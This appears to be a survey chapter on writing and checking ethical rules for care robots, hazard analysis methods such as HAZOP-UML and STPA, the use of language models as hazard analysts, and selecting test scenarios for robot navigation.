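If a consistency check finds nothing wrong, the rules agree with each other and with the recorded purposes and concerns, but users could still hate the rules. Deleting the exception from R3, for example, would make the robot call an ambulance after every fall. The new rule would not conflict with R2 and would save the unconscious person, but it would remove the right to refuse that the exception protected. The software would report no fault unless someone had recorded that right as a purpose.

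When the check finds a conflict, at least one rule has to give way in some situation. People have to decide which one, and the check helps by giving them a concrete case to discuss. For one of Feng and colleagues' teams, the software produced a sequence of events in which a patient disconnected the sensors that track their health. The team had to decide whether this was bad and whether their rules should prevent it.

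### Helping people to state and repair rules

Lawyers and ethicists can take part in these discussions only if they understand what the software has found. Early versions of the software listed the value of every measure at every moment, which stakeholders found overwhelming. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) cut the list to the values that mattered and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each of them used the old version to repair a conflict and a case of insufficiency, and used the new version to do the same for two other systems.

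All four were faster with the new version. But they worked on different systems each time, and the new version also autocompleted rules, so the clearer messages may explain only part of the improvement. The doctor, using the old version, repaired the ALMI conflict faster than either person who used the new one. The new messages helped less with insufficiency. The software suggested existing rules that mentioned the relevant events, which was useful when it suggested three but much less useful with nine.

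Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain each conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to remove four deliberate faults from a set of rules. With the model, one group repaired all four ALMI rules in 12.5 minutes, and the other repaired all four rules for a forest drone in 25. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the model, and each repaired only two rules before time ran out. Because both groups used the model first, tiredness may have contributed to the difference, although practice should have had the opposite effect.

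A repair counted as successful in this experiment if the software no longer found a fault. By that measure, deleting the exception from R3 would be a successful repair. Faster repairs are therefore valuable only if someone also checks that the new rule still serves the original need.

Language models can also supply common-sense knowledge that the rules leave out. A checker treats the names in the rules as unrelated labels. If one rule requires a robot to mute notifications when its battery is low and another requires it to send the user a warning, the checker finds no conflict, because nothing in the rules connects muting with warning. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to propose such connections for the same nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist then reviewed its 103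 proposals and accepted 53. With these added, the checker found 13 more faults: six conflicts that occur every time a rule applies and seven redundancies.

It would help with ALMI to recognise that an unresponsive person cannot assent. But the researchers asked the model only about capabilities already on the list, and the original three rules do not mention responsiveness. The model could have produced this connection only after someone had added responsiveness to the list, and by then that person would probably have noticed the flaw.

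The same researchers ran a small experiment on writing rules from scratch. A philosopher and a psychologist, working without guidance, wrote 19 rules for a health app, none of which conflicted. A lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the capabilities of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 rules, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped systems and also used the automated checks. They finished with 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot, with all the faults removed, but this second round took at least twice as long as the first.

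The participants were again co-authors, and the comparison mixes different people and systems. Even so, it suggests that developers should not be too reassured by a short set of rules with no conflicts, because it may cover very little.

All these tools depend on people who write rules professionally or have been taught how. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step, in which users put their own wishes into words. In the study, 26 software engineering students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming tool. GPT-4o rewrote the requirements using what participants had said about their background, and participants compared the two versions.

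Participants generally preferred the new versions and found them closer to what they had meant. In 43 per cent of cases, the model had added something they considered important but had not stated. They found factual or logical errors in 5 per cent. Nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus, although 20 of the 26 participants reported that no important detail was missing.

This is encouraging, because unstated needs are hard to uncover in interviews. But participants knew that an AI had written the new versions and judged only how good they seemed. A person who reads a sensible suggestion may also adopt it as their own wish, which is misleading if they didn't already have that wish. The participants were also used to describing software, and Mircea and colleagues warn that the results may differ for patients or older people, who are the likely users of a care robot. Current models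 would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but the user would still have to confirm each change.

### How needs get lost

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the requirement gap to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. With robots, developers may also drop or distort a need because the robot cannot sense what the need depends on. Each of these causes requires a different response.

*Omission* is the simplest kind of loss. R3′ does not cover a person who refuses help and later passes out, so someone has to add that case. A list of concerns helps, but only with cases that somebody has thought of.

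*Ambiguity* is harder to notice because everyone may agree on the words. Several papers discuss a rule for a nursing-home robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show that "unless" can be read in two ways. Someone who hears that Ana will attend a meeting unless she is in Rome will probably conclude that she will miss it if she is in Rome, but the sentence leaves open that she might join remotely. They therefore translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which doesn't specify what happens if B is true.

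Similarly, a rule in the ALMI language stops applying when an exception is met that has no instruction of its own. "Call an ambulance unless the person refuses" would therefore allow the robot to call one even if the person refuses, whereas a nurse would understand the rule to forbid it. The rule needs an explicit ban on calling in that case, which R3 includes.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, rewrite the curtain rule with "if", "then" and "else" instead of "unless". Their version begins with an instruction to open the curtains if the user is dressed. It omits the user's request and the robot's explanation. They presumably assume the user has asked, but a robot that followed the new wording literally would open the curtains whenever the user was dressed.

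They also try to make "undressed" precise by letting users score their clothes. A user might give a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5 and a shirt 0.4, and count as dressed at a total of 0.8 or more. She is then dressed in a nightgown, or in a shirt and trousers together (0.9), but not in trousers alone. This lets two residents have different standards of modesty, which a single definition would not. But they must turn a feeling about privacy into numbers, which many people would find harder than answering a question about a particular nightgown.

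Conflict can exist between rules or between people. Software can detect a conflict between rules only if both are on record. If a developer records only the caregiver's view on whether residents may return from therapy alone, the rules will be consistent and no check can reveal that residents disagreed. Calinescu and colleagues recommend that stakeholders negotiate which values take priority, and note that they also need a way to decide when to stop negotiating.

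*Change* makes a once-correct rule outdated. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. Developers must therefore decide how long each answer remains valid. Permission to enter the bedroom might reasonably last a week, but a refusal of an ambulance should probably last only until the person's condition changes.

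Finally, some needs are lost because of limits on *what the robot can sense*. Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, adjusted for age. For a 40-year-old, they class a heart rate between 90 and 153 as medium and only one above 180 as high. Someone crying with a heart rate of 100 would not stand out on that measure, but someone who had just exercised might. A carer would look at the person's face. The written rule still contains the word "distressed", so a reader may not realise that its meaning has changed.

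If a need depends on something the robot cannot sense, developers can add a sensor, settle for a proxy or drop the need. Calinescu and colleagues add the option of stopping the project, which they regard as a good outcome if the robot cannot meet human norms with the available technology or money. That seems right in principle, but a company that has spent several years on a robot will be strongly tempted to accept a poor proxy instead.

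### Whether the requirement gap can be closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed. Developers would have to show that, in every relevant situation, the written requirements allow exactly the behaviours that the responsible stakeholders would accept. One way would be to record people's judgement of every possible behaviour, but Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons, of unequal strength, why this is not feasible.

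People can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. Because this knowledge is tacit, written rules are incomplete. To fill the gaps, developers can show people concrete cases, such as the sequences that a checker prints, and ask what the robot should have done. Tacit knowledge prevents certification only if there are too many cases to show.

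Developers can group cases that differ in no relevant way, so the number of cases is not the main difficulty, although Krentsel and colleagues argue that people cannot assess every one. For a fall, developers could ask a user about every combination of three facts: whether the person assents, whether they respond and whether the smoke alarm is sounding. That makes eight cases. The timing of events would add some more, but a patient user could still get through them in an afternoon.

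Other facts may matter too: the person may be lying on the floor to stretch their back, or may have answered too quietly for the microphone. Going through the eight cases cannot show that no other facts matter. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point when they write that a complete description of the relevant conditions would close the model gap. This reason therefore holds, but because the list of relevant facts is open-ended, not because it would produce too many cases.

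Their remaining reason is that people refine their wishes as they see a system at work. Someone may not realise that a human should approve large refunds until an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure one. The robot-arm users whose priorities shifted after they received the arm are evidence that this happens with robots too. This reason is the hardest to answer, because even a perfect record of what people want today could be wrong next month. But it applies to some needs much more than others. People may well change their minds about how often a robot should remind them to eat, but few seem likely to decide that they want a robot to ignore an unconscious person.

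Developers could also try to train a program to predict people's judgements. Krentsel and colleagues object that such a program might match every judgement collected so far and still get a new case wrong. This is true, but a nurse who predicts what her patient would want can be wrong in the same way, and uncertain predictions can still be useful.

They accept that the gap can be closed when people want something very limited. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If people want only the correct sum, discarding any overflow, developers can state this exactly and prove it for every pair. A button that cuts power to a robot's arm perhaps comes close to this, but whether a person who has fallen can reach the button is again an open-ended question.

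The argument therefore shows that developers cannot get a certificate, but not how wide the gap is for a particular robot, which depends on how much work they put into narrowing it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend building prototypes, writing down boundary cases and collecting examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They also suggest asking reviewers to look for a system that meets the written requirements but defeats their purpose. For R1, a reviewer might describe a robot that finds the user busy at lunchtime, puts off the reminder and never gives it. None of the three sample rules forbids this, and a user with mild cognitive impairments could easily miss the meal.

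## Deriving test scenarios from possible harms

Without a method, reviewers rely on luck or experience to think of problems such as a lunch reminder that never comes. Hazard analysis is a more systematic way to look for *hazards*, which are situations that can lead to harm. Analysts start from a description of ordinary use, change one detail at a time and ask whether anyone could get hurt. Testers can then act out the dangerous versions.

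### Changing one detail of an ordinary task

Guiochet's *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) combines two older tools so that analysts can look for hazards before there is a robot to test. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries. A team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to quantities such as flow or temperature and asks, for example, what would happen if the flow reversed. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard set of diagrams for describing software and other systems. In HAZOP-UML, analysts apply the guide words to the parts of these diagrams.

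Guiochet's main example is MIRAS, a robotic walker for people in elderly care centres. It has a wheeled base and a moving handlebar, and it helps people to stand up, walk and sit down. The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the *use cases*, which are the tasks the robot helps with. For each, list what must be true before, during and after it. Standing up has nine such conditions. For example, the robot must be in front of the patient beforehand, and the patient must hold both handles throughout.
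2. Draw the sequence of messages between person and robot. Physical contact counts as a message: the patient starts the lift by exerting force on the handles.
3. Draw the robot's operating states and the events that move it from one to another.
4. Apply each guide word to each element. Six guide words apply to conditions, so the nine conditions for standing up give 54 possible deviations. Messages have a longer list, which covers their order, timing, recipient and content.
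5. For each deviation that makes sense, record its causes, its consequences and how serious they could be, and recommend a way to prevent or limit the harm.

Part of a table for standing up might look like this. The first row and the deviation and consequence in the second row follow Guiochet. The other entries are illustrations.

| Element | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
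|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery has enough charge | no | Robot starts the lift with too little charge | Hardware or software failure, or a wrong specification | Robot stops partway and the patient loses balance or falls | Work out the highest possible consumption and use the lowest estimate of charge |
| Robot is in front of the patient | no | Patient tries to stand while the robot is badly placed | Patient has pulled the robot to one side | Patient strains and falls | Check the position before each lift |
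| Patient holds both handles | other than | Robot registers two hands when there is only one | A bag hangs on the other handle | Patient twists and falls | Use sensors that can tell a hand from a bag |
| Patient's signal to start | early | Robot starts before the patient wants to stand | Patient leans on the handles to shift in the seat | Handlebar pulls the patient off balance | Require a signal that differs from leaning |

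### From a table row to a test

To turn the last row into a test, developers have to specify what the person does and how the robot should respond. A person sits in a chair with the charged walker in front of them. They take both handles, press down for one second to move back in the seat, and let go. Ten seconds later they press again and keep pressing to stand. The robot passes if the handlebar moves less than one centimetre during the first press and starts to rise within two seconds of the second press starting. The second condition is needed to fail a robot that never lifts anyone.

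The figures are examples, and developers would need to measure how long people press for each purpose. If some people press as long to shift in their seat as others do to stand, no time limit will separate the two, and the robot will need another signal, such as a button. A healthy tester should play the patient in the first tests.

For the battery row, Guiochet remarks that if the robot stops during the lift, the patient will most probably fall back onto the seat. That may be true early in the movement, but someone who is almost upright could cling to the handles or fall sideways. HAZOP-UML analysts list such assumptions for doctors and other experts to confirm. Testers can also test the assumptions on this list, in this case by cutting the power at several heights with a weighted dummy on the handles.

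### Results from three projects

Guiochet reports results for MIRAS and for two projects, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, on mobile robot arms that work near people in factories. One newly trained analyst did most of the work on each project, and a colleague revised it. Each study took less than half a person-month. These totals combine the use cases and messages:

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
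| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations interpreted | 768 (45%) | 297 (30%) | 152 (6%) |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards on the final list | 21 | 16 | 28 |

PHRIENDS and SAPHARI studied similar robots, but one analyst interpreted 45 per cent of the deviations and the other 6 per cent. The analyst who interpreted fewer deviations listed more hazards. That analyst may have skipped deviations that led to a hazard already on the list, or the two may have disagreed about which deviations were worth pursuing. Either way, the number of deviations interpreted is a poor measure of how thorough an analysis was.

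For MIRAS, a safety analyst and robotics experts had also held an ordinary hazard workshop. They found six of the 16 hazards that the HAZOP-UML analyst found. One of the ten they missed was that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The difference is good evidence that the diagrams help, although the comparison cannot reveal hazards that both analyses missed. The state diagrams added no new hazards but led to further recommendations.

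Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electric shock, which other standards cover. Analysts also need considerable expertise to word the hazards well. The diagrams omit surroundings such as lighting, which is a serious gap for a walker because someone may use it to reach the toilet at night.

### People as controllers

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, deals with accidents that can happen even when every component works. Analysts draw a loop showing the controllers (programs or people), the commands they give, the things they control and the feedback they receive. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a checklist for deciding whether harm could follow if a command were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped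 early. Analysts call the dangerous cases *unsafe control actions*. They then look for causes, such as poor feedback or a person's mistaken idea of what the robot is doing, and write a constraint to prevent the harm.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, applied STPA to MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms that hold a woman with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold her themselves because of the radiation. The radiographer approves the arms' movements and triggers the X-ray, and the patient can stop the robot by voice, so both are controllers in the analysis. The researchers analysed eight stages of the procedure and found 35 unsafe control actions by the radiographer and patient, and seven kinds of user error that could occur at any stage.

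In one case, the radiographer accepts the patient's posture before the patient has settled, so the robot plans its movement from a position she is no longer in. The arms can then push in the wrong place even though the sensors, planner and motors all work correctly. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore added a requirement that the robot wait for a minimum period after any change of posture before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray. They describe their requirements as testable, but a tester would still need to know how long the wait is and how much movement restarts it. Longer waits also keep a tired patient in an uncomfortable position, so testers should measure how long the arms hold her as well as whether they move too soon.

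Considering the radiographer and the patient separately helps in choosing remedies. The radiographer's errors mostly concern timing, attention and excessive trust in the robot. The patient is more likely to move, misunderstand an instruction or be unable to say that something hurts. She may meet the robot only once every three years, so training will not help her much.

Guiochet objects that STPA analysts do not model scenarios, and that calling users "controllers" is unclear when they interact physically with a robot. Stefanakos and colleagues largely avoid the first problem by drawing the whole procedure before they start the analysis, but they acknowledge that they relied on a modelled procedure and experts' assumptions because no clinic uses the robot yet.

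### Helping someone into a jacket

Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, used both approaches on a two-armed robot that helps people put on jackets, surgical gowns and shoes. They used SHARD for the robot's errors. SHARD is a variant of HAZOP with five guide words: "omission", "commission" (acting when it should not), "early", "late" and "value". They applied these to a diagram of the robot's actions and found 105 hazards. They used STPA for the user's errors and found 41 hazards.

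The researchers used each method on a different side of the interaction, so these counts do not show that guide words work better. They added STPA because they found that the guide words suited the flow of the software but covered some human aspects only superficially.

Users could lose their balance, get tangled in the garment or block the robot's path. They could also move suddenly, get distracted or change their minds halfway through. The robot can cause some of these problems by giving unclear information or asking for a movement that the person's joints do not allow. A test in which a healthy volunteer holds out both arms on request would miss that last hazard.

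A second researcher then looked for gaps in the analysis. It had not covered harm to nearby pets or relatives, and it could miss timing problems between user and robot and effects that build up over months. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "periodically", which might lead analysts to notice that giving help too often could make someone dependent on it. They also warn that an emergency stop can cause harm if the robot is dressing someone or helping them to balance. Such a robot should not pass a test just because it stops quickly.

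Both this team and the MammoBot team had a category called "annoyance", which includes hazards such as the robot keeping someone waiting. These hazards affect whether the robot's behaviour is acceptable, even if nobody gets hurt. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues note that they can make the user lose trust in the robot, and Stefanakos and colleagues concede that one category is too coarse for harms that range from irritation to deep distress or loss of dignity.

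### Language models as analysts

Working through thousands of deviations is tedious, so engineers have tried giving the work to language models. In *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, Jalali Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) had models apply STPA and another established method to people and robots taking products apart, with electric-car batteries as the case study. Their best system, GPT-4.1 with access to organised information from safety standards, scored 92 for hazard recall, which suggests that it found most of the hazards on the reference list. Recall doesn't measure how many hazards a model invents, or how many real hazards it finds that the list omits.

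*Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a laboratory scene containing 19 hazards. The model found 18 and missed a gas cylinder hidden behind another object. It also raised four false alarms. Two were real hazards with the wrong label, and two were hazards that did not exist, such as a container of flammable liquid. But spotting a loose gas cylinder is much easier than imagining what a frightened patient might do.

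Models have done worse when they had to write the analysis themselves. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, a study of industrial processes rather than robots, Qi and colleagues (2026) judged only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios semantically valid. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA.

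Some of these models are now old, but newer ones also have trouble with people's behaviour. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often wrote plausible hazards but left out important details of the situation. They also classified risk poorly, and the best scored only 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every risk class equal weight. A major cause was misjudging *controllability*, which is how well the people involved could avoid the harm. This is often the most important judgement for a care robot, because a nurse may easily dodge an arm movement that her patient could not avoid.

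A model's list can also affect the engineer who checks it. Siddique argues that engineers will spend most of their time verifying what the model listed and little looking for what it missed. For an elder-care robot, a model might list mainly collisions and mechanical failures, and the engineer might never think about users with dementia. Siddique estimates that verification would take 60 to 70 per cent of the effort, but this figure was not measured, and the argument is mainly theoretical. It is still plausible, and engineers can guard against the problem with little effort by writing their own list first and then asking the model for gaps.

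Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* recommends a different order. The model describes what the system should do, an engineer corrects the description, the model generates hazards from it, and the engineer reviews them. This should produce a tidier and more relevant list than asking a chatbot a single question would, but the engineer still sees the model's hazards before writing any of their own.

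### Predicting what people will do

All these analyses depend on correctly predicting how people will act. Stefanakos and colleagues list "over-trusting automation" as a user error but conclude that many risks come from "predictable and reasonable human behaviours occurring at unsafe moments". Separating error, reasonable misuse and reliance is useful because each needs a different test.

In an *error*, someone does something unintentionally or acts on a misunderstanding. A radiographer might misread an indicator and approve a movement too soon. Testers can reproduce this by giving the wrong command at the worst moment, then check that the robot refuses it.

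*Reasonable misuse* is deliberate use that makes sense to the user but that the designer did not intend. The nursing-home residents who feel dizzy on the way to therapy would lean on a robot built only to guide them. Testers who tell participants to "follow the robot" may never see this. They are more likely to see it if they ask people with poor balance to walk a long corridor and rest when they need to, with someone ready to catch them.

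*Reliance* develops when a robot works well enough that people stop checking it or lose the habit of doing the task themselves. A first session is unlikely to reveal this, so testers need to let the robot work correctly for some weeks and then make it fail. To test a medication reminder, they could use a harmless task instead of real medicine, skip one reminder and see whether the person notices.

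Guide words can help people identify hazards of relying on a robot if analysts apply them to what the user expects. In *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025), participants asked questions such as "what if this function came earlier than the user expects?" Five university researchers and 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 examined robots that could remind someone to take medicine, offer a video call to a lonely person or suggest exercises. The hazards they identified included a user starting to trust the reminder robot with wider medical matters, and a user no longer noticing when their own body needs exercise.

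These workshops show that people without engineering training can contribute to a hazard analysis, but not that the list was complete or that the hazards would occur in practice. The 13 pupils were much younger than the likely users, and older people would probably have raised other hazards.

Even a well-chosen group can examine only the functions that someone describes to them. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that starting from a fixed list of functions fails for robots that take open-ended spoken or written instructions, because each new instruction can create a new task. One response is to analyse hazards while the robot is in use. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model examines each command before the robot acts on it. The model checks the task, the surroundings and the user for four types of hazard (physical, psychological,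 operational and consequential), which gives 12 combinations.

This could catch a request no designer foresaw, such as an instruction to bring hot soup to someone whose hands shake. But the model needs information about the shaking hands, and its prediction of whether the person can avoid a spill may be wrong. Developers therefore have to test the hazard checker too, with requests that are safe for one user and dangerous for another.

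## Describing scenarios and choosing which to run

A hazard analysis may produce a sentence such as "a resident and the robot meet in a corridor and neither gives way". Nurses, engineers and residents can all discuss that sentence, but developers can't run it as a test until they specify details such as the width of the corridor and the resident's speed. Different combinations of these details give thousands of possible runs, and developers have to choose among them.

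### From a sentence to a single run

Roboticists have borrowed a way of describing scenarios from work on self-driving cars. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels of description: ordinary language for experts looking for hazards, ranges of values for engineers writing technical requirements, and exact numbers for testers who want to repeat a run.

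A *functional scenario* describes the encounter in words. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A *concrete scenario* fixes every parameter at one value. Here is one corridor encounter at all three levels, with illustrative figures:

| Level | The corridor encounter |
|---|---|
| Functional | A delivery robot travels along a nursing-home corridor. A resident with a walking frame comes out of a doorway ahead and walks towards it. They have room to pass. |
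| Logical | Corridor width: 1.6 to 2.6 m. Robot's top speed: 0.3 to 0.8 m/s. Resident's speed: 0.4 to 1.4 m/s. Resident's distance from the right-hand wall: 0.3 to 1.3 m. Gap between them when the resident appears: 1 to 6 m. |
| Concrete | Corridor width: 1.8 m. Robot's top speed: 0.8 m/s. Resident's speed: 0.6 m/s. Resident's distance from the wall: 0.9 m. Gap: 2 m. |

In the concrete run, the resident walks down the middle of the corridor, and a frame 0.6 metres wide leaves 0.6 metres on each side. If the robot is at top speed and neither slows down, they meet after 2 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 1.4 seconds.

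A logical scenario can also include the probability of each parameter value and conditions that link parameters, such as a minimum space beside the resident. A concrete scenario becomes a test only when someone adds the expected behaviour, such as the robot stopping or moving aside without touching the resident.

Each step down makes the scenario easier to run but excludes some possibilities. For example, "A resident walks towards it" could include someone who stops to talk to the robot, but none of the five parameters covers that.

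### Counting the combinations

If testers take six evenly spaced values from each range, the number of concrete scenarios is:

6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776

One simulator would need more than five days to complete all the runs at a minute each. A team testing in a real corridor, at five minutes per run including setup, would need 81 eight-hour days. Adding a sixth parameter with six values would multiply both times by six.

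Chur and colleagues describe several standard ways to run fewer combinations. *Each-choice* testing uses every value at least once, which takes only six runs here. *Base-choice* testing starts from one ordinary run and changes one parameter at a time, which takes 26 runs. Neither is good at finding failures that occur only in an unusual combination of values, such as a narrow corridor and a resident who appears very close to the robot.

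*Pairwise* testing covers every combination of values for every two parameters. The five parameters form ten pairs with 36 combinations of values each, so there are 360 combinations to cover. One run covers ten of them, so testers need at least 36 runs, and in practice a few more. However, a robot may fail only when three values occur together, such as a narrow corridor, a resident in the middle and a short gap. There are 2,160 combinations of three values, and 40 runs can cover at most 400 of them.

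Testers can also pick runs at random. This doesn't guarantee that they will try any particular combination, but they can keep adding runs as long as they have time. The table gives the chance that a set of runs includes one particular combination.

| Selection | Runs | A particular pair of values | A particular set of three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 7,776 | certain | certain |
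| Pairwise | about 40 | certain | at most 19% on average |
| Random | 40 | 68% | 17% |
| Random | 500 | almost certain | 90% |

Pairwise testing is clearly better for this purpose when there is time for only 40 runs. If a simulator can manage 500 runs, random selection also covers most sets of three values.

All 7,776 runs still leave gaps, because they use only the chosen values. A robot might pass correctly in a corridor 2 metres wide and wait correctly in one 1.8 metres wide, but hesitate between the two at 1.9 metres. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites evidence from self-driving cars that an evenly spaced grid can miss scenarios more critical than the ones it includes. Random selection can draw values from anywhere in the range, and automated search can concentrate runs where the robot comes closest to failing.

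Robotics researchers have published little on these choices. In their review, Chur and colleagues cite only one example of combinatorial testing, which concerns driver-assistance systems.

### Leaving the person room to respond

The five parameters describe how the resident walks but not how she responds to the robot, which is harder to write down. For robots that move among people, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) proposes that researchers define a scenario, evaluate the definition, and then publish it in a standard form so that others can use it.

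The definition covers the research context (such as indoor spaces with few pedestrians), the robot's task, the intended behaviour of the people, and what counts as success. Researchers record these on a "scenario card". The example card, for a "frontal approach", is close to the corridor encounter:

- **Setting:** a space wide enough for the robot and person to pass each other.
- **Robot's task:** travel from one side to the other.
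- **Person's behaviour:** travel in the opposite direction.
- **Measures:** whether the robot arrives and avoids collisions, and how comfortable and polite the encounter is.
- **Failures:** the robot hits the person or runs out of time.
- **Labelling criteria:** at the start they face each other and move towards each other, with enough room to pass.

Researchers can use the labelling criteria to recognise the same kind of encounter in recordings from a real building and compare it with laboratory runs.

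To evaluate the scenario definition, researchers first check whether a common scenario already meets their needs. They then run a pilot to see whether the scenario brings out the behaviour they want to study and whether their measures capture it. For example, they may want to know whether the robot moves aside early enough to reassure the resident. If she always appears one metre away, even a well-designed robot can't move aside in time, and a pilot would probably show this.

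The definition must also allow for the different things people do. Francis and colleagues warn against "solutionizing", which means prescribing behaviour so narrowly that the scenario excludes variants that occur naturally. Suppose the script has the person step to their right when the robot is two metres away. A robot that drives straight ahead will pass the test every time, because the person always moves out of its way. A robot that has already moved to its left to make room may do worse, because the person steps into its path.

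It is better to give participants a goal, such as taking a cup to the room at the end of the corridor, and let them decide how to get past the robot. A run still counts as a frontal approach if the participant stops halfway to answer the phone. But runs vary more when participants behave freely, so researchers need more runs to compare two robots fairly. For repeatable experiments, Francis and colleagues therefore allow a "playbook" of instructions, which can include variations such as some people being in a hurry.

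### Eight encounters with real people

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight controllers, the programs that choose a robot's movements, in eight scenarios with real people. The robot was a Jackal, a small wheeled model, moving at up to 0.6 metres per second in an area of four metres by five. Each controller ran five times in each scenario, for a total of 320 runs.

| Scenario | What the people do |
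|---|---|
| Passing | One person walks towards the robot in a hallway, keeping to the right |
| Overtaking | One person walks ahead of the robot in the same direction |
| Crossing 1 | Two people cross in front of the robot from the same side, one after the other |
| Crossing 2 | Two people cross from opposite sides |
| Crossing 3 | Three people cross in an X shape, two of them side by side |
| Narrow turn | One person comes out of the passage the robot is entering, and another walks around near its goal |
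| Mixed | One person stands still, one crosses near the start and one passes near the goal |
| Curious person | One person follows the robot's movements and blocks its path from about 50 centimetres away |

In the first seven scenarios, people treated the robot as another person and changed course only to avoid a possible collision. The curious person aimed to get in the robot's way but had no fixed route. This follows the advice to avoid tight scripts, and it tests the robot against someone who adapts to what it does.

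The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs. Of the 42 failures, 24 were timeouts after 60 seconds, eight were collisions with the surroundings, seven were collisions with people and three were faults in the navigation software. A test that counted only collisions would have missed the timeouts, in which the robot was too slow or got stuck, and which made up more than half the failures.

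Trepella and colleagues had rated the curious person as a hard scenario, but the robot succeeded in 37 of the 40 runs. It did much worse in the narrow turn, with 27 successes. This may be because a person who constantly watches the robot and keeps half a metre away also helps to prevent collisions, whereas someone coming round a corner may not see the robot in time. Blocking still affected some controllers, with average times to the goal ranging from 18 to 36 seconds.

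Participants' average ratings in the curious-person scenario ranged from 2.33 to 4.60 out of 5. The highest went to a controller that compares many possible paths and penalises those that crowd people. The ratings cover friendliness, naturalness and foresight. The researchers left out safety because they considered it meaningless when the person was deliberately seeking close contact. Omitting it makes sense for comparing controllers, but a care home would still want to know whether a confused resident who blocks the robot is safe.

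The choice of scenarios also affected which controller looked best. One very cautious controller completed all five mixed runs and got the highest ratings in them, but it failed four of its five narrow turns because it stopped at the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. Another controller was the only one to complete all 40 of its runs, but its average rating for passing was 2.25, compared with 3.85 for the favourite.

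Five runs are too few to settle most of these comparisons. A controller that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will complete all five runs about a third of the time. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Trepella and colleagues found only one significant difference in the ratings, for naturalness in the narrow turn, and they describe the other rankings as tendencies.

The 30 participants were aged 20 to 40, and most had some familiarity with robots. In the first seven scenarios they walked at no more than one metre per second, which is slower than a healthy adult's normal pace. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the robot would cope with someone hurrying, or with an older person who is unsteady.

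### Thousands of runs in simulation

Simulation makes many more runs practical. In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) present a tool that generates scenarios, runs them on many computers at once and collects the results. They tried it on a simulated TurtleBot 4, another small wheeled robot, with the widely used navigation software Nav2. They planned 20 runs of each of 5,480 concrete scenarios, which were split between tests of performance, robustness and safety.

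For the safety tests, they varied the route, the obstacles, the sensor errors and a software setting for the robot's size. The tool builds each scenario in order:

1. It loads or generates a floor plan. The campaign used five, including one based on a real university building.
2. It chooses a start and a goal, and checks that the robot can get from one to the other.
3. It places obstacles on or near the route. If they don't fit, it records that the scenario is impossible instead of counting a failure against the robot.
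4. It starts a simulator, runs the task and saves the robot's movements for later analysis.

The tool records the numbers that control its random choices, so another team can recreate the same scenarios. It runs every combination of the listed values, and Pasch and colleagues leave pairwise selection to future work.

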